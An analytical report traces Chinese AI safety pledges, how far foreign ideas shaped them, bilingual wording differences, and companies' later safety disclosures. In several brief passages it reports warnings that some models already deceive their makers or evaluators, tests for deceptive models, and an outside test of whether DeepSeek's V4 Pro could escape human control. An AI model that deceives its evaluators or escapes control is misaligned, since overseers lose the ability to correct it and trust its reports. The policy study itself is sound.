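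Both statements came out before the 2024 Commitments, but the Commitments contain no red lines, tripwires, registration or safety cases. They do share red-teaming and emergency preparation with the statements, but Chinese law had required emergency plans for network security since 2017, and CAICT was already collecting examples of red-teaming in the month of the Beijing meeting. The Commitments show almost no influence from the Dialogues, the best-documented channel between Chinese and Western safety experts.

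The Beijing statement may have influenced TC260's Framework 1.0. It calls for domestic registration of models and training runs "above certain compute or capability thresholds". Six months later, Framework 1.0 proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a certain threshold. The Seoul Commitments are a weaker match because their thresholds trigger safeguards or a halt, but not registration. Still, none of the Beijing signatories is known to have helped write Framework 1.0. The Venice statement can't have contributed, because the scientists issued it only a day before TC260 released the framework.

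The Shanghai Dialogue ended on 25 July 2025. The World AI Conference opened in the same city the next day, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, and the revised pledge and the Shanghai framework both came out around that time. The drafters must have finished most of their work by the time of the Dialogue, so it is better evidence of who knew whom than of where the two texts came from.

The London statement might have influenced the open-weight framework of November 2026. The statement, which Tsinghua University reproduces in Chinese and English, advises filtering hazardous biology out of the training data of open-weight models and delaying risky releases. The framework recommends both measures. But TC260 had already advised developers in 2024 to keep sensitive weapons data out of training sets, so the drafters didn't need the London statement for the idea of filtering.

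### How the early-warning threshold reached Shanghai

The Venice statement defines an early-warning threshold as a level of capability at which a model may cross or come close to crossing a red line. Models below the threshold need only limited testing, while models above it need more rigorous assurance. The yellow line in the Shanghai laboratory's December 2024 paper works in the same way. Yang and Lu signed the Venice statement before they wrote the paper, so they must have known about the earlier proposal.

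The Venice statement says its approach "builds on and harmonizes" existing voluntary commitments, such as responsible scaling policies. One of the signatories was Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, whose scaling policy was then a year old. He may have explained the policy to the Shanghai scientists, but they could also have read it online. In either case, the idea went from Western company policies into a statement that Chinese and Western scientists had agreed on, and from there into a paper from Shanghai.

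The term also appears in the founding document of CnAISDA, the network that represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. Elmgren and colleagues quote the document, from February 2025, as calling for "early warning thresholds" for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng, who are among CnAISDA's leaders, had all signed the Venice statement five months earlier. Chinese disaster officials have used "early warning" for decades, so the phrase on its own would be weak evidence, but its combination with capability thresholds and catastrophic AI is much more specific.

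### Seven intermediaries

Andrew Yao, the only Turing Award winner in China, is dean of Tsinghua's College of AI and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which co-hosted the Shanghai Dialogue. Zhang Ya-Qin founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research and was once president of Baidu, which signed the 2024 Commitments. Both men have taken part in all five Dialogues, so they helped shape the joint statements. Yao probably also had some say in CnAISDA's founding document, but this is a guess based on his helping to lead the network and speaking at its launch. No evidence connects either man with the pledge or the Shanghai framework, and Zhang's former job at Baidu does not establish a connection.

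Xue Lan and Fu Ying are closer to the government. Xue is dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is CnAISDA's main public spokesperson. They signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements and are well placed to bring such ideas to officials. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, suggest that the CnAISDA group may be influencing China's leadership, and cite a speech by Xi Jinping. They may mean his remarks to the Politburo in April 2025, in which the call for early warning and emergency response resembles the Venice statement but resembles China's older emergency-management law at least as much.

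Zeng Yi's name appears on more of the relevant texts than most people's. He directs a centre for AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, belongs to the United Nations' advisory body on AI, and signed the first three Dialogue statements. Separately, Zeng, Guan and colleagues argue for red lines to prevent existential risks from AI. In 2026 he co-led a report on frontier AI for the World Internet Conference. None of this shows that he had a role in the 2024 Commitments.

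Brian Tse has the clearest link of any intermediary to a Chinese counterpart of a scaling policy. Concordia AI, which he founded and runs, co-wrote both the Shanghai framework and its open-weight companion. According to a biography from a Singapore conference, SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), he is also a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, and used to advise the Partnership on AI, an American non-profit. Because Tse has ties to both communities and led one of the organisations that wrote the frameworks, there is no need to infer influence on them from meetings.

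Wei Kai matters most to the origin of the 2024 Commitments, and his foreign contacts are the least documented. He directs the AI institute at CAICT and chairs the AI Industry Alliance's general working group. Given those posts, he very likely read the Commitments before they came out and may have helped write them. But he first signed a Dialogue statement in July 2025, seven months after their release. His colleague Hu Naying, who chairs a governance group in the alliance's safety committee, also signed for the first time then.

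Another CAICT official, vice president Wei Liang, was listed as a speaker for CnAISDA's launch in Paris in February 2025, also after the pledge, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*. The public record doesn't show Wei Kai among foreign specialists in 2024, though he may have met them for years without signing anything.

### What CAICT and the companies knew before the pledge

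The most direct contact over the Seoul text took place before the summit. Singer reports that the creators of the Seoul Commitments approached Chinese companies after realising how much an international agreement would need them. He adds that the companies' absence wasn't necessarily due to lack of interest. He devotes one sentence to the approach, doesn't name the companies or his source, and doesn't say whether the creators showed anyone a draft.

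The approach probably didn't give the drafters anything new to read. The Seoul Commitments had been public for seven months when the Chinese pledge appeared, and CAICT summarised them in a report of its own that December. But the approach may have helped CAICT decide what to leave out, if several companies told the organisers that they couldn't accept thresholds or a promise to halt and CAICT heard about it. That would explain why the pledge contains neither, but no company has described the conversation, so this is speculation.

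CAICT also worked with Tse's organisation, Concordia AI, to collect examples of good practice in March 2024. Concordia AI could easily have passed on Western material. This partnership is the best evidence of a personal route to CAICT before December 2024, but it doesn't show that anyone at Concordia AI saw a draft of the pledge or suggested any of its wording.

CAICT's staff follow foreign AI policy as part of their job, so they would know people like Tse whether or not they borrowed from abroad. If such a contact would exist in 95% of cases with borrowing and 90% of cases without it, finding one raises a 50% probability of borrowing to only 51%. The Venice evidence is much stronger because it connects named people, a specific idea and two texts three months apart.

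Contact can also result from agreement rather than cause it. Zhang Peng, Zhipu AI's chief executive, signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, and in May his company was the only Chinese one to sign in Seoul. He may have become convinced in Beijing, or he may have gone there because he already took the risks seriously. Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, also signed the Beijing statement, but ByteDance was not among the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul.

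CAICT already knew about Seoul's thresholds when it omitted thresholds from its own text, and it needed a text that seventeen companies would sign. Its lack of a signatory in Venice is therefore a weak explanation for the omission, even though the Shanghai laboratory had two signatories there and proposed thresholds three months later.

### British testing software in Shanghai

Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, software developed by the UK's AI Safety Institute, in the model evaluations it published in July 2025. Inspect runs a model through a set of tasks, scores the answers by a method the tester supplies, and records the results. The use of this software makes the transfer from Britain to China certain. A shared choice of test, such as whether a model can break into a server, would be weaker evidence because two laboratories might choose it independently.

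It is also quite narrow. Inspect is open-source software, so the Shanghai evaluators could download it without knowing anyone in London. They could also use it without sharing the British institute's view of which risks matter, because testers choose their own tasks. Elmgren and colleagues cite Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who saw the evaluations moving closer to British and American ones in both the risks studied and the methods. Anthropic's scaling policy was one of the models for the Shanghai work, so Clark had some reason to welcome the resemblance, but the topics of the tests support his observation.

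The software tells us nothing about the 2024 Commitments, which were seven months old by then and came from a different institution.

### A report with Chinese and British leaders

By November 2026, some documents had become hard to classify as Chinese or Western. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) comes from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of a Chinese government conference. The document's two co-leads are Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a University of Cambridge researcher who had signed the Shanghai Dialogue's statement.

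The contributors from CAICT include Wei Kai and Hu Naying. Nine of the seventeen original signatories of the 2024 Commitments, or companies in the same groups, also took part: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, MiniMax, 360, China Mobile and China Telecom. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI are not on the list. The Internet Society of China, which organised the 2002 self-discipline pledge, contributed through its AI committee.

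The Europeans include Tom David of GPAI Policy Lab in France, and Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI. Papadatos helped write the risk management framework that has nearly the same title as the Shanghai framework. Murray co-wrote the study that scored twelve companies' scaling policies and found them weak. So people who had designed and criticised such frameworks advised on the same report as the institute that drafted China's industry pledge.

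Where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends testing models for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting capability thresholds in advance, and keeping the option of a shutdown. CAICT had left such thresholds out of the 2024 Commitments. Its staff contributed to the new report, but the report represents the writing group's views and not those of any institution, so their contribution doesn't mean that CAICT changed its position.

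The long list of names also makes it look as if the foreigners wrote more than they did. Everyone in the writing group comes from Chinese universities, a Beijing institute or the conference itself. The contributors include anyone who supplied content or comments, and a comment could be as short as a paragraph or as long as a section. Still, the title page doesn't show which country a given threshold in the report came from.

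The mixed authorship comes almost two years after the pledge, so it isn't evidence of similar collaboration in 2024. In the meantime, CAICT's staff had signed a Dialogue statement, joined CnAISDA and worked on this report. Foreign ideas would have had many more routes into a document CAICT drafted in 2026 than into one it drafted in 2024.

### Ideas travelling out of China

Information about AI safety also went from China to Western institutions. Before the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Concordia AI wrote a report in English on AI safety in China, which it says Tse shared with other attendees. British officials preparing the Seoul summit could therefore have known about Chinese research and company practice. It is uncertain whether they used any of it, or whether CAICT used their work.

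The Beijing red lines are another candidate. Chinese and Western scientists agreed on them two months before companies in Seoul promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* counts 24 signatories and says they included UK government officials, which would directly link the red lines to one of the Seoul summit's hosts. However, IDAIS's own list of 24 names doesn't identify anyone as a UK official. The Seoul organisers also didn't need the red lines, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies with thresholds in 2023.

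Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin also co-founded the Dialogues, so the meetings were not a purely Western initiative. Singer, Elmgren and Guest trace Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, well before the first meeting, but they still see CnAISDA as an example of foreign ideas changing as they spread into a different political system. They treat people like Yao and Fu as policy entrepreneurs who chose which ideas to adopt and fitted them to Chinese politics, which is close to what Acharya calls localisation.

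The intermediaries have been fairly open about their sources when they write as scientists. The Venice signatories named responsible scaling policies, and the Shanghai researchers named Anthropic's. None of the seven has publicly explained where the text of the 2024 Commitments came from, including Wei Kai, who is the most likely to know.

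## Signs that the documents address foreign readers

CAICT gave Chinese and foreign readers different reasons for the revised pledge of July 2025. The Chinese preamble describes self-discipline as key to winning society's trust (社会信任), while the English version that CAICT published with it describes it as critical for gaining "the trust of the international community".

CAICT changed the presentation more than the contents. The promises that follow are nearly the same in both languages, so CAICT wasn't overstating to foreigners what companies had promised.

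### Where the Chinese and English differ

| Passage | Literal meaning of the Chinese | CAICT's English |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble: who launches it | Members of the China AI Development and Safety Research Network | "members of China AI Safety and Development Association" |
| Preamble: purpose | Win society's trust (社会信任) | "gaining the trust of the international community" |
| Preamble: oversight | By all sectors of society (社会各界) | "the oversight of all stakeholders" |
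| II: testing | Red-team models before release or update | "rigorously test AI models" |
| III: secrets and private data | Models must not output them illegally (非法输出) | "Prevent unauthorized outputs" |
| VI: purpose of AI | Help with the challenges society faces | "addressing pressing challenges faced by society" |
| VII: education and training | Help bridge the intelligence divide (智能鸿沟) | "bridging the global intelligence divide" |

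The change from "society" in the Chinese preamble to "the international community" in the English is the hardest to explain as loose translation. Chinese has an ordinary phrase for the international community, 国际社会, which CAICT uses in its January 2026 report. Two more characters would have made the Chinese preamble match the English, so someone either left them out for Chinese readers or added the idea for foreign ones.

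The word "global" in the English version of the seventh promise has a similar effect, making the divide a gap between countries. The Chinese sentence is about popular science, skills training and AI literacy, and a Chinese reader could take the divide to be between people in China who can use AI and people who can't.

The English version also makes the pledge look less traditional than it is. The Chinese preamble refers to accepting supervision from all sectors of society, which is close to the alliance's 2019 draft, in which companies accepted "society's supervision". The English refers instead to "all stakeholders", which sounds more like the language of an international conference. CAICT used a Chinese term for stakeholders (利益攸关方) in the fifth promise, but not in the preamble.

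Most of the other differences are probably a translator's habits. "Rigorously", "pressing" and, in the fourth promise, "robust" have no counterpart in the Chinese. They make the English sound firmer but add nothing to the commitments. The translator also wrote "abuse" for 滥用, where English-speaking safety specialists would normally say "misuse", and someone trying hard to impress those specialists would probably have used their term.

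The English version of December 2024 already had "the trust of the global community", so the shift from "society" to "the global community" may be older than the revision. This is unconfirmed without the Chinese original, which the China AI Industry Alliance posted on WeChat. The alliance's 2024 English begins the sentence "We deeply understand that self-discipline commitments are key", which follows the 2025 Chinese almost word for word, and more closely than CAICT's own 2025 English does. The Chinese sentence therefore probably dates from 2024, and the translator may already have made the change then. But the 2024 original could also have said 国际社会 ("international community"), in which case CAICT removed the international reference from the Chinese text while preparing to launch it to a foreign audience.

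### What CAICT changed for Shanghai

CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, released the 2025 Commitments Framework on 26 July 2025, at a session CnAISDA hosted at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and an industry ministry think tank released it with him. CAICT reports that a vice mayor of Shanghai and an official from the national economic planning agency spoke. The audience included Andrew Yao and three foreign winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and David Patterson.

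In the new seventh promise, companies committed to take part in global dialogue on AI safety, share their experience of managing risks, and help spread AI skills. This matched the session's topics, which according to CAICT included international cooperation and the intelligence divide. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Elmgren and colleagues describe as stressing international collaboration and help for countries to build their own capacity. The Seoul signatories had promised to share information but had promised nothing on education or the divide, so this promise more likely came from Chinese diplomacy.

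The change to the sixth promise is harder to explain by the intended audience. In 2024, companies promised to assess "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in applications such as agents and robots. CAICT replaced this with a promise to assess and prevent the misuse of AI in frontier fields and high-risk scenarios.

The new wording could cover help with weapons or cyberattacks, which would interest foreign safety researchers. But the revision deleted "uncontrollable elements", the closest the pledge came to mentioning AI that escapes human control, though the phrase may have referred only to something like a robot behaving unpredictably. The Shanghai meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety had ended the day before with a warning that some models already deceive their makers, and two CAICT officials had signed it. The revised pledge also lacks early-warning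 thresholds for catastrophic risks, which CnAISDA's own founding document called for. Both omissions would be odd if CAICT was tailoring the text to foreign experts on extreme risks.

The additions may have been meant for other foreign readers. The seventh commitment would matter more to governments in Africa or Southeast Asia that want access to AI than to a researcher at a British safety institute.

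### Who signed the revised pledge

The 2024 Commitments end with a list of seventeen companies, but the revised pledge ends with its seventh promise and has no list, which has caused some confusion.

| Date | Event | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | The first companies sign the 2024 Commitments | 17, including DeepSeek |
| July 2025 | Companies disclose how they are carrying out the 2024 Commitments | 18 |
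| July 2025 | CAICT and other institutions release the 2025 Commitments Framework | None listed |
| January 2026 | CAICT updates its count for the 2024 Commitments | 22 |

Elmgren and colleagues write that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". They don't say which companies were present, and CAICT's account of the launch doesn't mention any company signing. The preamble attributes the pledge to the members of CnAISDA, whose founders are universities, laboratories and think tanks, so it may well be that nobody had yet asked DeepSeek to sign.

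CAICT says that 22 companies had signed the 2024 Commitments, five more than the original 17, but it describes the 2025 Framework only as released. It doesn't name the five new signatories. Eighteen companies disclosed their practices in July 2025, so at least one from outside the original 17 was taking part by then.

The best guess is that CAICT published new terms in July and meant existing signatories to adopt them later. When it announced the revised pledge, it said it would work with "the signing companies" (签署企业) to put the Framework into practice through disclosure and testing. That phrase most naturally refers to the companies that had signed in 2024. The pledge could also be read as a plan for CAICT's future work, but it is written as a set of promises, which its preamble calls a code of conduct.

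Elmgren and colleagues may have learned something at the conference that they didn't publish, so they could still be right about DeepSeek. But without a list of signatories, DeepSeek's absence is not evidence of its attitude to safety.

CAICT may have launched the company pledge without any companies' signatures because it needed something to present on 26 July, or because collecting 22 signatures from competing firms takes months.

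### The network behind the revised pledge

CnAISDA began in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Concordia AI lists eight founding members: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, CAICT and another government-affiliated think tank.

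The Paris summit was a good place to present a Chinese equivalent of foreign safety institutes. China sent a vice premier as Xi Jinping's special representative, a much more senior official than the vice minister it had sent to Bletchley Park in 2023. China and more than 60 others signed the summit's final statement, but the United States and Britain did not.

Like the pledge, the network's name differs between Chinese and English. The Chinese name puts development before safety and calls the body a research network, while the English name puts safety first, as in "AI safety institute", and calls it an association. Elmgren and colleagues point out that "network" is more accurate, because CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions.

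CnAISDA's main job in 2025 was to represent China abroad, and Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to take part in global governance. It wasn't set up to test models at home, although the Third Plenum's call for a system to supervise AI safety had led many observers to expect an institute that would. According to Elmgren and colleagues, it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, and its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's.

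The lack of a Chinese-language website is the most suggestive of these signs, because an organisation trying to guide Chinese companies would want a site they could easily read. However, CAICT already had a Chinese website for the 2024 Commitments, so CnAISDA may not have needed its own. Its small secretariat doesn't make the whole network a façade either, since some of its members do test models, and Canada and France also built their institutes from existing centres.

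Its outward role also faced obstacles. In March 2025, a month after the launch, the United States put the Beijing Academy of AI on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfers. Elmgren and colleagues expected the listing to discourage contact, although it doesn't forbid conversation.

There is little sign that the network had changed much by the start of 2026. CAICT's January report mentions it under international cooperation, for hosting a side event at the 2025 Shanghai conference. The report's description of the revised pledge, in a section on industry practice, credits CAICT with leading the release and doesn't mention CnAISDA. CAICT's name was apparently enough for Chinese companies, and this is some of the best evidence that the CnAISDA label was mostly for use abroad. However, CAICT also had a reason to take the credit in its own report. The findings on staff and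 budget date from 2025, and the network could have acquired both since.

### Release dates and foreign events

China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. In CAICT's summary, the Initiative calls for a system to test and assess AI by level of risk, and for managing each level differently. DigiChina reports that China's delegation to Bletchley consisted of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology. In the declaration, China and the other signatories resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety".

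Singer says that China often praises Bletchley and regards the Initiative as complementary to it. The Initiative has had readers at home as well as abroad. It gave Chinese institutions a domestic document to cite, and TC260 and CAICT have both cited it.

If the other documents were also for foreign readers, their release dates might cluster around foreign events.

| Document or body | Released or launched | Nearby international event | Gap |
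|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | Bletchley summit | Two weeks before |
| 2024 Commitments | 24 December 2024 | Paris summit, 10–11 February 2025 | Nearly seven weeks before |
| CnAISDA | February 2025 | Paris summit | At the summit |
| 2025 Commitments Framework | 26 July 2025 | World AI Conference, Shanghai | At the conference |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Xi and Trump's meeting in Washington, 25 September 2026 | Eleven days before |

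The 2024 Commitments fit the pattern least well. Their release on Christmas Eve was poorly timed to reach Europeans and Americans, and if the correct date is 1 December, they came out even longer before the Paris summit. According to Concordia AI, CAICT asked the signatories to report on their progress by 15 March 2025, a month too late for the summit.

The pledge was still useful to a foreign analyst in the weeks before the Paris summit. Singer wrote about it on 28 January and hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul Commitments at the summit. This later use does not explain why CAICT released the pledge when it did.

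TC260 released Framework 3.0 in September 2026, when the two presidents were about to meet. It had also released both earlier editions in September, so the date is weak evidence that the release was timed for the meeting.

### The audience at home

The pledge has also been used within China, which suggests it wasn't meant only for foreigners. CAICT asked signatories for details of their safety teams and evaluation datasets so that it could compile good practices for the rest of the industry. In its Chinese-language report of January 2026, CAICT proposes building on the pledge with tests that would check whether companies' disclosures are true. The report is mainly for Chinese industry, with chapters on banks, hospitals, transport, energy and telecoms.

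The revised pledge also reached a wider Chinese public through the technology news site IT之家, which reprinted the Chinese and English texts from CAICT four days after the launch. The site kept most of CAICT's announcement but left out a sentence saying foreign experts at the conference had highly praised China's work on voluntary commitments.

CAICT wrote that sentence in Chinese, presenting foreign approval as an achievement that Chinese readers should know about. An institute under MIIT might want foreign praise partly because it impresses officials in Beijing. If so, CAICT addressed the English preamble to foreigners partly to improve its standing at home.

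Western governments also use AI pledges to court foreign opinion. The UK government announced the Seoul Commitments as a "historic first" for companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East, and drew attention to the signatories from China and the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu AI's signature was valuable to the British because it made the pledge look global. When the European Commission announced the first signatories of its AI Pact, it noted that they included multinational corporations. An English version and a diplomatic launch are poor evidence that the Chinese pledge was only for show, just as this publicity is poor evidence that the Seoul Commitments were.

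Some foreign readers also read more specific commitments into Chinese statements than the original wording contains. *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), gives an example from the Shanghai conference of July 2026, which it calls a "shopfront" for Chinese AI products and governance. Xi Jinping endorsed 开源开放, accurately translated as "open source and openness", and the Wall Street Journal and others took him to be backing open-source AI models. According to the newsletter, the slogan dates from China's 2017 AI policy and covers the sharing of almost any useful research or technology, so it leaves room to keep the most powerful models closed.

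### Rejecting a slowdown in September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of three American AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, called for slower development of the most powerful models. Beijing disagreed with them, although agreeing would have been an obvious way to look responsible to Western safety experts if that was its main aim.

An editorial in China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, called the proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to a Reuters report carried by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. The editorial added that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". Global Times accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook". On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called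 for AI that benefits everyone.

TC260 published Framework 3.0 the same day, which added warnings about models that deceive evaluators and threaten human survival. So the government was taking the danger seriously in a technical document for developers and regulators while its spokesmen accused Americans of fearmongering. If it had been trying to reassure Western safety experts, it would more likely have put the warnings in the press conference.

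The rebukes make more sense as messages to other audiences. One was Washington, where Xi was about to meet Trump. Lim (2026) argues in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal say when countries set standards for AI. Another was the developing world, where countries that want cheap access to AI have little reason to welcome a slowdown agreed by three American companies. At the July conference, Xi had offered developing countries 5,000 training opportunities and AI centres run with bodies such as the African Union and the Arab League. ASPI notes that MIIT, the CAC and the economic planning agency each published an international plan for AI during the conference.

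On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, addressed domestic readers in a government outlet, writing that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. He called for stronger AI security but presented the danger as foreign.

Beijing hasn't always objected to delay. In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, according to the CNA report. In the same report, Brian Tse says that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". In September Beijing rejected a slowdown on terms that American companies had set. If CAICT did borrow from the Seoul Commitments in 2024, a similar reluctance to follow foreigners would have been a good reason not to mention them, but the omission would also make sense if it hadn't borrowed from them.

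## What the companies did after signing

For about a year and a half after the 2024 Commitments, Chinese developers published little about the safety of their models. Those that had also signed the Seoul Commitments did hardly better than the rest. In the second half of 2026, several large developers began to publish outside tests, delay releases or restrict dangerous capabilities. One of them, Moonshot AI, had signed neither set of commitments. The developers were probably reacting more to increasingly powerful models, and the pressures that came with them, than to anything they had signed.

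### What companies reported to CAICT

In July 2025 CAICT and the alliance opened a website showing how signatories were keeping their promises. CAICT reports that eighteen companies disclosed 43 practices, including how they organise safety teams, set baselines, red-team models and respond to emergencies, but it doesn't name the companies. Concordia AI describes the entries as brief summaries of common practices, too generic to give much insight into any one company. Forty-three is also a modest total, since one practice from each company for each of the six promises would have made 108.

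The website listed five new signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. All five have systems and customer data to protect, but none mainly develops advanced language models. The pledge was gaining members as a general security promise rather than one about frontier risk.

When CAICT asked for these reports, it had pointed signatories to OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. The replies don't seem to have resembled those policies, since CAICT's summary mentions baselines but no capability thresholds or conditions for halting. Elsewhere in its report, CAICT describes what some signatories do:

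| Company | Practice |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | Checks on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property throughout a product's life |
| China Mobile | Internal guidelines on the risks of AI infrastructure, services and applications |
| iFlytek | Code audits and penetration tests of its training platform and model interfaces |
| Tencent | A tool that scans AI software components for vulnerabilities |
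| Ant Group | Content controls for its assistant Zhixiaobao |

These are compliance and computer security. For frontier risks, CAICT uses foreign examples. It illustrates limits on dangerous capabilities with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and tests for deceptive models with work by Anthropic, OpenAI, Apollo Research and LASR Labs. CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, among others, for their help with the report, so these companies had a chance to supply their own frontier examples if they had any.

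We would expect this result if the pledge came from Chinese sources, because companies would keep doing what the law and ordinary security practice already required. But the result is weak evidence about where the wording came from, since a company could keep a promise borrowed from abroad in the same way.

CAICT knows more about these companies' models than it has published. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of the political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI, reports that in July 2025 CAICT released safety evaluations of 15 models from three signatories, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. But CAICT keeps most of the results it reports anonymous, which spares companies embarrassment and makes it hard for customers to avoid the worst models.

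Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks in February 2026. CAICT then invited companies to register for tests that June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. If CAICT named the companies that did badly, the tests would come closer to enforcing the pledge than anything else now does.

### A count of 857 releases

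In October 2026 the American research firm SemiAnalysis released a much broader review. According to The Indian Express, it covered 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (Zhipu AI), MiniMax and StepFun.

SemiAnalysis counted only specific results for a named model. These could come from tests of harmful output, privacy, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. It didn't count general claims that a company had trained or tested its model for safety.

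| Releases | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All models reviewed | 857 | 100% |
| With a published safety result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
| With such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| With no safety disclosure that SemiAnalysis could find | 813 | 94.9% |

The 13 releases missing from the table presumably came with a safety statement that didn't meet the definition. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

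The review measures what companies publish, so it doesn't show how much testing they do. A company that files a chatbot with the CAC has to test it, but the results go to regulators. The 2024 Commitments don't require companies to publish test results either. A signatory could therefore keep its promises on testing and disclosure without adding to SemiAnalysis's count of 31.

The total also counts minor variants and flagship models equally. Nine companies can hardly have launched an average of 95 major models each in under six years, so many of the 857 were probably small updates or specialised versions that few developers anywhere would test separately. Without comparable figures for American companies, it is unclear how unusual 3.6% is.

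A breakdown by company and year would be more useful for judging the pledge. Seven of the nine companies signed it, while Moonshot AI and StepFun did not. If the seven disclosed more after December 2024 and the other two didn't, the pledge might have made a difference. The published totals combine both groups and include almost four years of releases from before the pledge.

### Companies that signed both pledges

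Of the three companies that signed both pledges, Zhipu AI joined the Seoul Commitments at the start, while MiniMax and 01.AI joined shortly before the Paris summit, as MLex (2025) reported on 7 February 2025. Signatories' safety frameworks were due by that summit, which began on 10 February, so Zhipu AI had almost nine months to write one and the other two had far less time.

Elmgren and colleagues wrote later in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul Commitments. Zhipu AI still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) on 3 June 2026. The index doesn't cover MiniMax or 01.AI, so their position after 2025 is less certain.

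For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Overall scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Pledges signed | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seoul | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Seoul | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Seoul | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | Seoul | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | Both | D- (0.88) | F | D- |
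| Alibaba Cloud | Chinese | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | Seoul | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | Chinese | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | Seoul | F (0.33) | F | F |

Z.ai, which signed both the Seoul pledge and the Chinese one, scored 0.01 points higher than Alibaba, which signed only the Chinese one. That small lead may be because Z.ai answered the institute's survey while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Since the previous edition, Z.ai's grade had fallen from D to D- and DeepSeek's from D to F. On this evidence, signing the Seoul pledge made almost no difference to what Chinese companies did.

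The Future of Life Institute says that the three Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulations rather than "independent safety leadership". It criticises their deference to government guidance on existential risk as "complete passivity". This again fits companies that mostly follow domestic rules. But the reviewers worked mainly from public documents, so a company that tests its models carefully and reports the results only to the regulator would get little credit.

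Western signatories did better at publishing frameworks than at implementing them. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published one. Anthropic and xAI said they had substantially implemented theirs, while OpenAI was still working on it. The institute couldn't tell how much of their frameworks Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented.

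A company's own account of what it did after signing is weak evidence. By the summer of 2026, the index found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a deployment decision. The index still recommended that Mistral, a French company that had also signed in Seoul, publish a full framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line.

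The Chinese signatories stand out for publishing no framework at all. Several Western companies also failed to keep the Seoul Commitments in full, so if that failure proved a company had signed for show, the same conclusion would apply to them too.

### The change in late 2026

*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg opinion column from 1 December, gives five examples of Chinese companies taking safety more seriously. The table lists them beside the pledges each company had signed.

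| Company | 2024 Commitments | Seoul Commitments | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Yes | No | Published an 81-page system card for Hy4, with outside tests of frontier risks |
| DeepSeek | Yes | No | Commissioned an outside test of whether V4 Pro could escape human control |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | Reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages |
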